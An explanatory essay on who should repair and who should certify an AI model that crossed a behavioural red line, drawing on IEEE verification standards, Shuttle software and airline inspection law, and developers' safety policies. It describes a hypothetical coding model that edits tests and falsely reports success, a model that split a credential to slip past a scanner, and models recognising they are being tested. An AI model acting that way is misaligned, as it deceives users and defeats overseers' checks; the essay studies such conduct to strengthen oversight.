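# Should the engineers who fix a misbehaving AI model also certify it safe?

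## How a misbehaving model is repaired and cleared for use

A large AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which a developer sets by training. Developers shape the model's behaviour by training it on examples, rewarding some outputs over others, and surrounding the finished model with instructions and filters, rather than by writing the behaviour line by line. When a model does something its developer has said no model may do, the developer takes it out of use or restricts it. Somebody then has to repair the model, and somebody has to decide whether the repair is good enough. The dispute is over whether the same people may do both.

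In a hypothetical case, a company sells a coding model that customers let work unattended on their software. Customers often ask the model to change the code until it passes every test, a test being a small program that checks whether the software does what it should. In some sessions, the model instead edits the tests so that they pass, leaves the software broken, and reports success at the end. The company has a written rule that its models must not mislead users about their work, so it withdraws the model from unattended use.

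### Conduct and capability

A rule of that kind is a behavioural red line, meaning conduct that a developer has said a model must not show if it is to stay in use. Many of the written limits on AI models instead concern what a model is able to do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve developers' policies by the evaluation group METR, begins with capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risk and its developer would need new safeguards. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had reached one. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company had determined that an unreleased model, Astra, presented a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and its own policy committed it to pausing development at that point. The ability to carry out an attack was enough to cross that threshold, whether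 or not Astra had attacked anyone.

The technical word for what a behavioural line concerns is propensity. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the European Union's voluntary code for providers of the most advanced models, has separate lists for the two. Under capabilities come offensive cyber skills and the ability to evade human oversight. Under propensities, which it glosses as "inclinations or tendencies", come lawlessness and a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways. Providers who sign must define their risk tiers by capabilities and may add propensities if they wish, so the behavioural side is optional at the point where it would bind. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) draws a similar distinction between "concerning propensities" and "dual-use capabilities". (Campaigners use "red line" more broadly. The call that The Future Society, in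 *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026), describes covers applications and capabilities as well as behaviours.)

The distinction matters for repair. A developer can leave a dangerous capability in place and add safeguards, such as admitting only vetted customers. The coding model's ability to edit files isn't dangerous in itself, and the model needs it for the job, so the repair has to change when the model uses it.

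### Why a disposition is hard to confirm as gone

A programmer can usually fix an ordinary software bug by changing particular lines of code, then rerun the input that used to fail and trace why it now succeeds. A model's unsafe propensity is not located in particular lines of code. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes unsafe propensities as tendencies that emerge unpredictably as models grow, without anyone explicitly teaching them. Model outputs also vary from run to run, so one good answer to a prompt that used to fail is weak evidence that the model has been fixed.

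Testers judge a repair by how often the model still misbehaves. Suppose the company's records show tampering in 2 per cent of sessions. An unrepaired model would then have about a 36 per cent chance (0.98 to the fiftieth power) of completing fifty test tasks without tampering. Three hundred clean tasks are far better evidence, because an unrepaired model would manage that only about once in 430 attempts. But even that result is compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a true rate of nearly 1 per cent. If customers run 50,000 sessions a week, there could still be almost 500 cases of tampering each week.

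This arithmetic assumes that the test tasks resemble the real work, which is the weaker part of the inference. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured what models would do if they had dangerous tools. Models with low rates of using them in standard tests, such as OpenAI's o3 at 2.2 per cent and o4-mini at 7.8 per cent, had much higher rates under pressure, up to 59.3 per cent. Those models are old now, but the point about testing still applies. A model may also recognise a test. The Decoder reported that when OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research trained models against covert scheming, they found signs that the models knew they were being tested, which put the measured improvement in doubt.

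Nor is less of a propensity always better. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put this into a formula. For a capability, the standard model from psychological testing gives the chance of success on a task as $\sigma(a(\theta - b))$, where $\theta$ is the ability, $b$ the difficulty, $a$ the steepness of the curve, and $\sigma$ an S-shaped function that climbs from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. For a propensity they multiply two such curves:

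$$\sigma(a(\theta - b_l)) \cdot \sigma(a(b_u - \theta))$$

and rescale the product so that its peak is 1. Success is now likely only while $\theta$ lies between a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$. In the coding case, a model too ready to alter tests cheats, and one too reluctant refuses when a customer asks it to correct a test that really is wrong. Whoever checks the repair has to look for both.

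The same work gives some grounds for optimism, because propensities the researchers estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on tasks outside it. But these were traits such as risk aversion and a preference for red over blue, which there is little reason to expect a model to hide. The researchers also warn that the usual single score for a propensity shifts with the mix of situations in the benchmark, so whoever picks the situations has considerable influence over the result.

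### From detection to a remedy

Engineers first find the misbehaviour through complaints, routine monitoring and deliberate attempts to provoke it. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes an OpenAI method in which reasoning models search real conversations for user responses that suggest a model has done something wrong. Engineers then diagnose the cause. In the invented case, they find that training rewarded the model whenever all tests passed, and that some training exercises let it write to the test files, so it was rewarded for editing them. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, likens patching marginal issues over and over to sitting on a time bomb, which is a reason not to skip diagnosis, however tempting, and just suppress whatever the last complaint was about.

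The quickest fix that changes the model itself is to return to an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights. This discards everything the model has learnt since, and it works only if the copy was saved before the model developed the tendency to misbehave. To judge that, engineers may be relying on old tests that missed the behaviour the first time. If they then repeat the same training, they should expect the same misbehaviour.

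Changing the reward addresses the cause of the misbehavior. The company can lock the test files during training, or score the model against a hidden copy of them, so that tampering earns no reward. But a new reward changes the model only through further training, and it blocks only the ways of cheating that someone thought of.

Retraining changes a model's weights, and there is decent evidence that it can change how likely the model is to misbehave. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents retrain small open models to correct ten kinds of failure, with about half an hour on a single processor for each attempt. One was reward hacking, which means exploiting a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants, and includes test tampering. The best method for reward hacking closed 96 per cent of the gap between the original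 model's score and a perfect one, averaged over the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve. For sycophancy, or caving in to a user's stated belief, the figure was 26 per cent. For all ten failures, the leading method also raised the score on a benchmark the agents never saw, so the gains were not limited to the tests they were working on.

Two limits of that work matter directly for a coding model. Reducing one failure can worsen another, and the researchers did not check whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning (training by reward) on other tasks, which is how a developer would probably keep improving such a model. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* also warns that training on examples of bad behaviour may make later instances harder to identify. The model might learn to tamper less, or to tamper in ways that the old detector misses.

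A filter or monitor inspects what enters or leaves the model and blocks it, pauses the session or alerts a person, but does not change the model's weights. The propensity to misbehave remains, and it will show in anything the filter does not inspect. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a scanner blocking a model's use of an access credential, after which the model split the credential into two fragments to get past the scanner. Before restoring limited access, the company added a monitor that follows the whole session.

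The system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's first message, is the easiest thing to change. The coding company could add a rule against editing tests within an hour. But the rule would have to override habits the model learned in training, and OpenAI found its models worse at remembering instructions over long runs, which are the ones customers leave unattended. Developers usually combine remedies. xAI lists safety training, system prompts and filters together, and says it may shut a system down until it has a more targeted response.

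### Four jobs

After the repair, someone has to test the model, judge the result and authorise its use. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* describes a loop in which a provider that finds a risk unacceptable restricts or withdraws the model as necessary, applies mitigations, and assesses the risk again before going ahead. It sets the order of the work but leaves open who does each part. The work involves four jobs that people often fail to distinguish.

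1. Making the fix. The team that trained the coding model locks the test files, corrects the reward and retrains. Whoever does this work, on the model or on its safeguards, is the fixer.
2. Producing the test evidence. Someone writes 300 coding tasks, runs the retrained model on them and counts. It tampers in none, and in four it refuses a legitimate request to correct a faulty test.
3. Judging whether the evidence suffices. Someone decides whether 300 tasks are enough, whether they are hard enough, and whether four refusals matter. This person or team is the certifier, whether or not they also give the final permission.
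4. Giving permission. An executive takes the verdict, sets it beside the customers who are waiting and the safeguards around the model, and decides on return to service, which means putting a model back into use after its developer withdrew or restricted it for misbehaving.

Published rules contain a loose version of this division. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) quotes a measure of the European code that requires providers to assign four responsibilities for risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. This requirement does not by itself forbid giving several of them to one person.

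Of the jobs involved in clearing a model, people most easily confuse gathering evidence with judging it, because a test result can look like a decision. A dispute over xAI shows the difference. In 2025 the company's written criterion for deploying a system was a dishonesty rate below one in two on a benchmark called MASK. When it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, it stated that the MASK results did "not currently pose serious concerns", because it did not expect people to use the model as a general assistant. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that the criterion made no exception for intended use. Neither side disputed the results, but they disagreed about whether the results justified the release.

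Separation of duties is a rule that no one person or team may both carry out a task and approve the result. A company can divide the four jobs of fixing the model, gathering evidence, judging that evidence and giving permission at any of three points, and it could describe any of these divisions as separation. If the coding company divides them after the fix, the training team hands over the retrained model, and other people write the tasks, read the results and decide. If it divides them after the evidence, the training team runs its own 300 tasks and an outsider rules on the results, seeing only what the team chose to test. If it divides them after the judgement, the training team declares its own model fixed and an executive also signs the form, but the team that made the fix is still certifying it.

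A company can also divide the work at two points. It might hire outside testers and then let the training team decide what the findings mean, so that the evidence is independent but the training team still judges its own work. How independent the groups on either side of a division must be in their thinking, management and budget is a separate question.

### The question

After a model crosses a behavioural red line and a fixer repairs it, a certifier judges whether the repair is good enough for the model to return to service. Should the developer bar the fixer from also acting as the certifier?

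Engineers who worked on a repair and are accountable for its delay may read more into the evidence than it supports, which is one reason to bar them from certifying the model. If they also control the testing, they can keep adjusting and retesting the model until it passes, even if it still misbehaves.

One argument against a separate certifier is that the engineers who made the repair know what it changed and where it is likely to be weak. A certifier without that knowledge may pass a bad fix or reject a good one. Adding a second party also takes time, and each side can end up relying on the other to catch the fault.

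## What makes a checker independent

If the fixer can't certify the model, the job could go to a colleague at the next desk, a testing team elsewhere in the company, a hired firm, or perhaps another copy of an AI model. Each would depend on the fixer in a different way. Engineers who build safety-critical software have dealt with such differences for decades through independent verification and validation (IV&V), in which people outside the development team check that software meets its specification and its users' needs. For the coding company, verification would establish whether the retrained model stays within the company's written tampering limit, and validation would establish whether customers can safely let the model work on their software unsupervised.

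### Three kinds of independence

The standard definitions of independence come from standard 1012 of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body. A non-binding annex to the 2004 edition divides independence into technical, managerial and financial parts (IEEE, 2005).

Technical independence means that the checkers took no part in the development and form their own understanding of the problem and of how the system solves it. IEEE requires this because people too close to a solution overlook subtle errors. The requirement also covers tools, so checkers use or build their own tests. If a separate tool, such as a full simulator, would cost too much, they first test the shared one to make sure it doesn't hide the errors they are looking for. Suppose the coding company's certifier reruns the fixer's 300 tasks with the fixer's tampering detector. If that detector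 checks only for edits to the test files, both the fixer and the certifier will miss a model that has learnt to change the settings that control the tests.

Managerial independence means that the organisation responsible for the checking is separate from those that develop the software and run the project. The checkers choose what to examine, which methods and schedule to follow, and which problems to pursue. They report to the developers and project management at the same time, without needing the developers' approval first.

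Financial independence means that the developers do not control the checking budget. IEEE's concern is that someone could divert the money partway through, leaving the checkers unable to finish in time, or at all. A certifier who may set 5,000 tasks but has computing time for only 300 is not independent in practice.

A checker's freedom to choose what to examine matters more after a repair, because the repair can invalidate results that were sound before. NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023) tells checkers to assess how proposed corrections affect checks they have already completed, and to plan to repeat those checks where necessary. If the company let a certifier look only for tampering, the certifier would not find out that retraining had made the model refuse legitimate requests or mislead users in some other way.

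### Five forms of IV&V

IEEE describes five common arrangements and rates each kind of independence in them as rigorous, conditional or minimal.

| Form | Who does the checking | Technical | Managerial | Financial | What closer contact brings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | An organisation separate from the developer | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous | No independence given up; a good working relationship gets findings back quickly |
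| Modified | A separate organisation reporting to the company that manages the whole project | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous | One company manages development and checking, which saves the customer time |
| Integrated | A separate organisation working beside the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous | Checkers see unfinished work and return findings fast |
| Internal | The developer's own staff, preferably not those who did the work | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Checkers already know the system |
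| Embedded | The developer's own staff, attending the same reviews as the developers | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Rapid feedback on whether developers are following procedure |

The right form depends on how serious a failure would be. According to IEEE, regulations generally require the classical form where an error could cause loss of life, loss of a mission or serious social or financial loss, and the modified form suits systems one level below that. Projects tend to get internal checking when nobody has specified how independent the checkers should be. Its weakness is that the checkers may share the assumptions that kept the developers from seeing the error, and may face pressure from the same peers.

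Embedded checkers have a narrower job than the table suggests. They confirm that the developers followed the agreed process, but they aren't asked to make a fresh assessment of the solution or run their own tests. This doesn't count as certifying in the sense used here. At the coding company, they could truthfully report that the training team had completed every step of its repair procedure, and the model might still tamper.

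IEEE (2025) published the current edition, 1012-2024, in August 2025. It covers whole systems and hardware as well as software, sets minimum checking tasks for four levels of criticality, and applies to both maintenance and new development. The ratings in the table come from the 2004 edition.

### The Space Shuttle's software

In 1988, NASA brought in an outside firm, Intermetrics, for independent verification and validation (IV&V) of the Shuttle's flight software. A review after the Challenger accident had found that IBM was carrying out the supposedly independent checks on software it had written itself. NASA nearly abandoned IV&V in 1992, when the Shuttle programme office wanted to end the arrangement. The office thought that the developers' own checks had matured, and that the $3.2 million a year, out of roughly $100 million for the software as a whole, might be better spent elsewhere.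 NASA asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science and engineering, whether it still needed the outside check.

In *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993), a National Research Council committee concluded that the process was not adequate without independent checking. Each developer had reason to consider only its own components, so errors in how the components worked together could be missed. Someone also had to monitor the quality of the process over time, particularly as experienced engineers left a mature project for newer ones. The committee admired the teams' emphasis on consensus but worried that it could stifle individual doubts, though it had found no instance of this.

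Intermetrics and its subcontractor had written or prompted 37 reports of discrepancies in the software. Twelve concerned errors that could have destroyed the Shuttle or killed its crew. Four of the most serious reports involved the interface between IBM's primary software and the backup software written by another firm, Rockwell, and one described a sequence that could have shut down all the main engines. By IBM's own measures, which the National Research Council committee cited, its internal checks caught 98 per cent of errors before it released each version, so the outside checkers found these potentially fatal errors among the small share that remained.

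This record is good evidence that extra checking helps, but weaker evidence that independence does. By then the outside team had 24 skilled people, who would probably have found something wherever they worked in the organisation, and the committee had no equally large team inside IBM to compare them with. NASA had also told the committee not to evaluate the contractors' performance. The committee found this difficult because the case for the checking function rested partly on what those firms could do.

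The outside team that checked the Shuttle's software, Intermetrics, had too little independence. The National Research Council committee judged its technical independence good, but found little managerial or financial independence, because the Shuttle programme office supplied both its budget and its instructions. After a report of a fault in arithmetic precision, the board that controlled the software asked the developers and Intermetrics to look for similar faults. Intermetrics built a tool and found more than 3,400 places where the primary software mixed numbers stored at different precisions. To save money, the programme office limited the detailed analysis to functions it classed as safety-critical, which left out a routine for calculating rendezvous manoeuvres.

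In May 1992 the crew of Endeavour tried to reach a satellite that needed repair, but the routine failed to produce a solution because of a mismatch in precision. NASA nearly called off the rescue before ground staff sent up a value that worked. The committee thought Intermetrics "may well have discovered" the error if it had been free to continue. Nobody can know whether it would have, and Intermetrics regarded the work as systems engineering, separate from its IV&V role. Still, Intermetrics had its own staff and tools and had found faults of the same kind before the office that wanted to save money decided where it should stop.

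The committee recommended moving responsibility for IV&V outside the Shuttle programme and the NASA centres that developed and operated the software. By the time of the final report, NASA had agreed to keep IV&V permanently, but in its existing form.

The Shuttle arrangement was of the modified form, whose financial independence IEEE rates as rigorous because the checkers have a separate budget. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software* is harsher, pointing out that checkers in this form take money and direction from the same organisation as the developers. That criticism looks right, because a separate budget protects a certifier only if the people waiting for the verdict cannot cut it. The two sets of definitions are otherwise very alike, but this is weak confirmation of either, since Roger Fujii sat on the National Academies committee and later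 chaired IEEE's working group.

### Who may inspect an airliner's repairs

Much of the Shuttle team's work concerned upgrades. For repairs, the closest legal model is US airline maintenance law, under which mechanics fix an aircraft, inspectors check some of the work, and the airline returns the aircraft to service. Section 121.371 of the federal aviation regulations (eCFR, *Required inspection personnel*) sets the central rule that no one may perform a required inspection on their own work. The inspector must also have the right training and authority and be working under the supervision of an inspection unit at the time, so briefly borrowing a mechanic from another aircraft would not be enough.

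The rule on organisation is looser. Section 121.365, in eCFR's *Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, and Alterations*, requires an airline to separate inspection from maintenance below the level of management that has overall responsibility for both, so one director may run the two. Under section 121.369, only supervisors in the inspection unit or someone at that director's level may overrule an inspector. A maintenance foreman therefore cannot overrule one to get a late aircraft out. In IEEE's terms, the law is strict about who did the work but only moderately strict about management, and it does not require separate funding.

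The inspection requirement also covers only some repairs. Each airline makes its own list of work that needs a required inspection, which must include at least anything that could endanger the safe operation of the aircraft if someone did it badly or used the wrong parts. Work belongs on the list because of how bad the result of a mistake could be, however unlikely the mistake. Reconnecting a flight control would qualify, but replacing a reading lamp normally would not. This lets an airline save its inspectors for work where an error could bring down an aircraft.

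The rule allows no exceptions, which is easier to live with because it covers only a short list of dangerous jobs. Its history helps explain why it is so firm. The regulator introduced it after investigations of several major accidents and its own surveillance exposed weaknesses at some airlines, especially in inspection. An earlier draft let officials waive the separation if they judged it unnecessary or infeasible. The Federal Aviation Agency's *Requirements for Air Carrier Continuous Airworthiness Program* (1964) records that a commenter objected, arguing that separation was necessary in every situation. The agency agreed for required inspections and deleted the waiver.

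The separate rules for repair stations require an inspection before return to service but contain no list of required inspection items, according to AviationPros' *Four Eyes*. That duty comes from the rules for operators. Having the rule also doesn't ensure that operators put it into practice. When the regulator sampled the manuals of charter and other commercial operators, it found that many gave general policy where they should have described how to carry out the inspections, according to AIN's *FAA Clarifies Continued Airworthiness Inspection Provisions* (2022). The regulator attributed this partly to subjective guidance and poor inspector training.

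When a model crosses a behavioural red line, the repair belongs on the AI equivalent of the airline's list almost by definition, because the developer has already decided that such conduct is serious enough to keep a model out of use. An adjustment to the tone of the model's replies does not belong there. The airline's manual must contain the standards and limits for accepting or rejecting work, so an aircraft inspector can check whether a cable's tension, for instance, is within limits. A model's certifier has no such manual for deciding whether 300 clean coding tasks are enough. The verdict therefore depends more on the certifier's own understanding of the problem, so technical independence matters more than it does in aircraft inspection.

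Airlines must also guard against honest error when they service twin-engine aircraft that fly long routes far from an airport. They must avoid servicing two similar critical systems in the same visit where improper work could make one fail. If they cannot avoid this, either different technicians must do the two jobs or a second qualified person must directly supervise one technician doing both. In either case, a qualified person must then test the result. A competent technician who has misunderstood the procedure will probably repeat the mistake on the second system. A second technician helps only if that person does not share the misunderstanding.

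### Why separate people can share an error

One technique IEEE suggests for checking reused software is to build a separate prototype and compare the outputs. The comparison could miss an error that both programs share, but IEEE expects that two independent sources will seldom produce similar errors.

Some engineers hoped to make critical systems safer by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the programs vote. This works best if the programs fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who later chaired the Shuttle committee, tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). They gave 27 students at two universities the same specification, for software that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each student wrote a program without consulting the others,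 and every program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs.

The programs were individually good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave the right answer more than 99.9 per cent of the time. If $p_i$ is the failure rate of program $i$, and failures are independent, the chance that at least two programs fail on the same input is

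$$1-\prod_i(1-p_i)-\sum_i p_i\prod_{j\neq i}(1-p_j),$$

that is, one minus the chance that none fails and the chance that exactly one does. With the failure rates that the researchers measured, this predicts about 125 shared failures in a million inputs. They counted 1,255. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

The students had not copied from one another. Some made the same natural mistake: four compared the cosines of angles where the specification called for comparing the angles themselves, which does not always give the same result at limited precision. More generally, some inputs are harder than others, and separate people tend to stumble on the hard ones. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had worked out the mathematics a year earlier. Let $\theta$ be the chance that a randomly chosen programmer gets a particular input wrong. The chance that two programmers, working apart, both get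 it wrong is $\theta^2$, and averaged over all inputs this comes to

$$E[\theta^2]=(E[\theta])^2+\mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

Multiplying the two average failure rates gives only the first term. The variance term raises the joint failure rate unless every input is equally hard.

When two people tend to miss the same flaws, a second check can catch far fewer than their individual miss rates would imply. Suppose that 95 per cent of the flaws a repair might leave in the coding model are plain, and that the fixer and the certifier would each overlook 1 per cent of them. The other 5 per cent are subtle, and each person would overlook 60 per cent of those. Each then misses about 4 per cent of all flaws. Multiplying their overall miss rates gives a chance of about 1 in 640 that both would miss a given flaw, but the actual chance is about 1 in 55, because the subtle flaws are hard for both of them to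 spot. The second check is still worth having, since it more than halves the number of missed flaws.

The programmers in the experiment were students solving a single problem, and Knight and Leveson confined their conclusion to that problem. All 27 were also doing the same task, whereas a certifier who tries to break a finished repair is doing a different task from the fixer who made it. If the certifier looks for flaws in a different way, those that are hard for the fixer to see may not be hard for the certifier. A second person who merely repeats the fixer's reasoning provides much less of this benefit.

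### Hard cases

Suppose the coding company's training team has locked the test files, corrected the reward and retrained the model. The easiest certifier to find would be a colleague on the same team who did not work on the fix. That person would not be inspecting their own work, but would share the fixer's manager, deadline and tools, and would not answer to a separate checking unit, which the airline rule requires. IEEE would call this arrangement embedded, or internal at best. The colleague may know better than anyone where the repair is likely to be weak, so the company should want their criticism and ideas for tests, but it should not rely on their signature to certify the model.

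It is harder to say whether a separate team under the same executive is independent. Airline law expressly allows this arrangement if the two teams are separate below that executive. The Shuttle case suggests that an executive under pressure to restore the model could leave the verdict alone but narrow the tests or shorten the time for them. The arrangement is defensible if the company fixes the certifying team's budget before testing starts, lets the team choose the tests, and has it send its findings to someone above the executive as well. The executive can still return a model to service against the team's advice, but has to do so openly.

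A contractor's independence also depends on how much control the developer keeps over it. If the person who controls the training team's budget chooses the tests and can decline to renew the contract after an unwelcome report, the contractor may be less free than an internal team with a protected budget. If the company's board holds the contract, the arrangement comes closer to IEEE's classical form. An outside evaluator who works inside an AI company resembles the integrated form, which gives quick feedback but risks the evaluator adopting the developers' view. The contractor must also have had no part in the repair, or it is reviewing its own work, which financial auditors call self-review. Intermetrics, which checked the Shuttle's flight software, had this problem to some degree because it also supplied the compiler that translated the software into machine instructions. To its credit,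 it reported errors in the compiler's library, but a sound arrangement would not depend on a firm's willingness to report its own errors.

Both sets of rules allow a former fixer who has joined the checking team to certify other people's repairs. The airline rule bars people from certifying an item of work they performed, while IEEE's definition of technical independence excludes anyone who was involved in developing the software. With a model, it is hard to say where an item of work ends. An engineer might design the coding model's reward in March, move to the checking team in June, and in September have to judge a repair that adjusts the same reward. The airline rule would let the engineer certify the repair because someone else made it. IEEE's definition would exclude them, which is the better result here because the 'fix' rests on their own assumptions about what to reward, and a waiting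 period of a few months would not change that.

Advising on the work raises a similar difficulty. In 2003 Air Midwest flight 5481 crashed on take-off from Charlotte after a mechanic misadjusted its elevator controls. According to Aviation Maintenance Magazine's *Mis-rigging Mishap*, the mechanic had never done that job on that type of aircraft and was learning it from a quality assurance inspector. In *Loss of Pitch Control During Takeoff Air Midwest Flight 5481*, the US accident investigators at the NTSB listed the inspector's failure to detect the fault among several contributing causes, along with the airline's poor oversight of the maintenance station. The NTSB wrote in a later letter that a step the mechanic skipped would probably have alerted either of them to the fault. One accident cannot prove that the coaching caused the inspector to miss it. But an inspector who has just taught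 somebody a job has already formed a view of what doing it properly looks like, and so has a certifier who sat in on the fixers' design meetings and told them which reward to try.

The last candidate is a second copy of the AI model that wrote the fix. Experiments by Chen, Wen and Kirchner showed that AI agents can already carry out such repairs, and the company could easily ask a new session of the same model to check the result. The new session would have no memory of making the repair, so it might even satisfy a literal reading of a rule against inspecting one's own work.

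In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, examine the plan to use AI agents to research the safety of later models. They argue that agents that share weights, training data and training pressures are likely to share errors, and that agents trained against the same flawed reward inherit its biases. They imagine ten research papers by one AI agent, each giving evidence that the next model is safe. The papers are reassuring if their findings are independent, but if all ten rest on the same mistaken assumption, the risk is much higher than they suggest. The overall verdict could then be badly wrong even if every paper is sound within its stated uncertainty.

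The same thing could happen at the coding company. Ten copies of the model each write 300 tasks, and the repaired model tampers in none of the 3,000. Taken at face value, this result puts the tampering rate below about 0.1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, a limit ten times lower than 300 clean tasks would give. But if every copy bases its tasks on the same idea of tampering, the extra 2,700 tasks provide almost no evidence about other kinds, and may even do harm by making the evidence look stronger than it is.

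Bowkis and colleagues argue that copies of a model can overlook the same flaw, but they do not measure how often this happens. They also count shared bias among human reviewers as a source of correlated error, so replacing the copy with a person reduces the problem without removing it. A model from another developer would have less in common with the fixer than a copy does, though the two may have learnt from much of the same text. A copy running in a new session can still catch a mistake that the first session made by chance, but it is much less likely to catch one that follows from how the model understands the task.

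An AI checker has no career to protect, but someone still writes its instructions, chooses what it sees and decides whether to run it again after an unwelcome answer. If whoever fixed the misbehaving model makes those decisions, the check is not independent, even if the checker comes from a different developer.

IEEE's rule for shared tools suggests a reasonable use for the copy. Before relying on it, a separate certifier can test it on several retrained models, including some known to still tamper, and count how many of those it identifies. If the copy does well, it can help write tests and search the results, while the certifier makes the judgement. The trial will not show how well the copy detects kinds of tampering the certifier did not think to include.

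## Who repairs and who clears models at AI companies now

Under aviation regulations, a mechanic who reconnects a flight control must have someone else inspect it. Engineers who retrain a misbehaving AI model have no equivalent rule. The large developers publish policies on dangerous models that are fairly precise about who makes the final decision at the top of the company, but much vaguer about who fixes a model and tests the fix.

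The policies also deal mainly with catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or an AI system sabotaging its developer's work, so the people the policies name might never review a coding model that edits its customers' tests.

### What three developers have put in writing

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the July version of its voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues then look for weaknesses in the draft, and Anthropic usually asks outside experts it trusts to do the same. The report and comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with the models it covers.

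The people who write the assessment therefore don't make the final decision. But the two people who judge the evidence also give permission, and one of them runs the business that is waiting for the model. The officer also interprets the policy where it is unclear. The policy doesn't stop an engineer who built a safeguard from being one of the experts who assess it.

As counterweights, at least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously and without going through the officer. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors, learn of the decision after the two executives have made it. The board and the trust must approve a Risk Report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk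 anyway.

Anthropic has to publish an analysis outside its regular schedule only when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or uses one internally that poses significantly greater risks. A repaired model will usually meet neither condition, so the public might first learn of the repair months after the model went back into use, when the next regular report lists it as a change in safeguards.

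OpenAI separates judging a model from giving permission more clearly than Anthropic does. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, staff report on a model's dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of employees from different parts of the company, reviews the reports and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee then accepts or rejects the recommendation. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. But the company's leaders appoint the group's members, so its managerial independence is limited. The framework tracks capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and none of these categories covers a model that misleads its users about their code.

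The 2025 revision of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* relies on a safety case, a structured argument that a model's risks are acceptable. Staff develop, test and improve safeguards in a single repeated process. A corporate governance body must then find the safety case adequate before the model's general release. The framework lists several internal councils as examples but doesn't specify which one decides in a given case. The governance body is outside the engineering team, but the engineers may have produced all the evidence it reviews.

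The table shows how much each company has put in writing about its decisions on dangerous models in general. "Stated" means the company names the person or body responsible. "Partly stated" means it gives only a loose description or lists more than one candidate.

| Company | Who fixes | Who tests | Who judges | Who authorises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Not stated | Partly stated: internal experts, with outside parties where appropriate | Stated: the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Stated: the same two people |
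| OpenAI, April 2025 | Not stated | Partly stated: staff, with outside testers in some cases | Stated: the Safety Advisory Group, which recommends | Stated: the chief executive or a delegate, with board oversight |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Not stated | Partly stated: staff who also develop the safeguards | Partly stated: an appropriate governance body | Partly stated: the same body |

The first column is understandably empty, since companies often reorganise their engineering teams and a public policy would soon be out of date. The gap matters because a rule against certifying one's own fix can't work unless somebody records who made the fix. The fixer may also be an AI model. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, Anthropic's model Claude devised the fixes and carried out the retraining.

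### When Anthropic must bring in outsiders

Anthropic has to obtain a full external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. The public version is significantly redacted if the cuts leave outside safety researchers unable to tell whether they agree with the report's conclusions. The officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust can each decide that a report is significantly redacted.

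A model crosses the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, automation plausibly explains much of the doubling, and even greater acceleration seems likely to follow. In November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

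On the most natural reading of the policy, that announcement means the first condition now holds, and Anthropic must seek external review of its next Risk Report if it significantly redacts the public version. That reading is open to some dispute, because the policy attaches the condition to a model that has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic was relying partly on models that don't exist yet. In its summary of its plans for this threshold, the company also promises external review, without mentioning redactions. Neither passage requires an outsider to judge whether a particular fix has worked.

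The trust can request a review even if the two conditions don't hold. Anthropic gave it that power in April 2026, along with the power to approve the choice of reviewers. The blogger Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested a review for the August 2026 report. The power could suit a disputed repair well, since the trust can request a review of just one section. But it would still be a review of a Risk Report, and somebody would have to tell the trustees about the repair in time.

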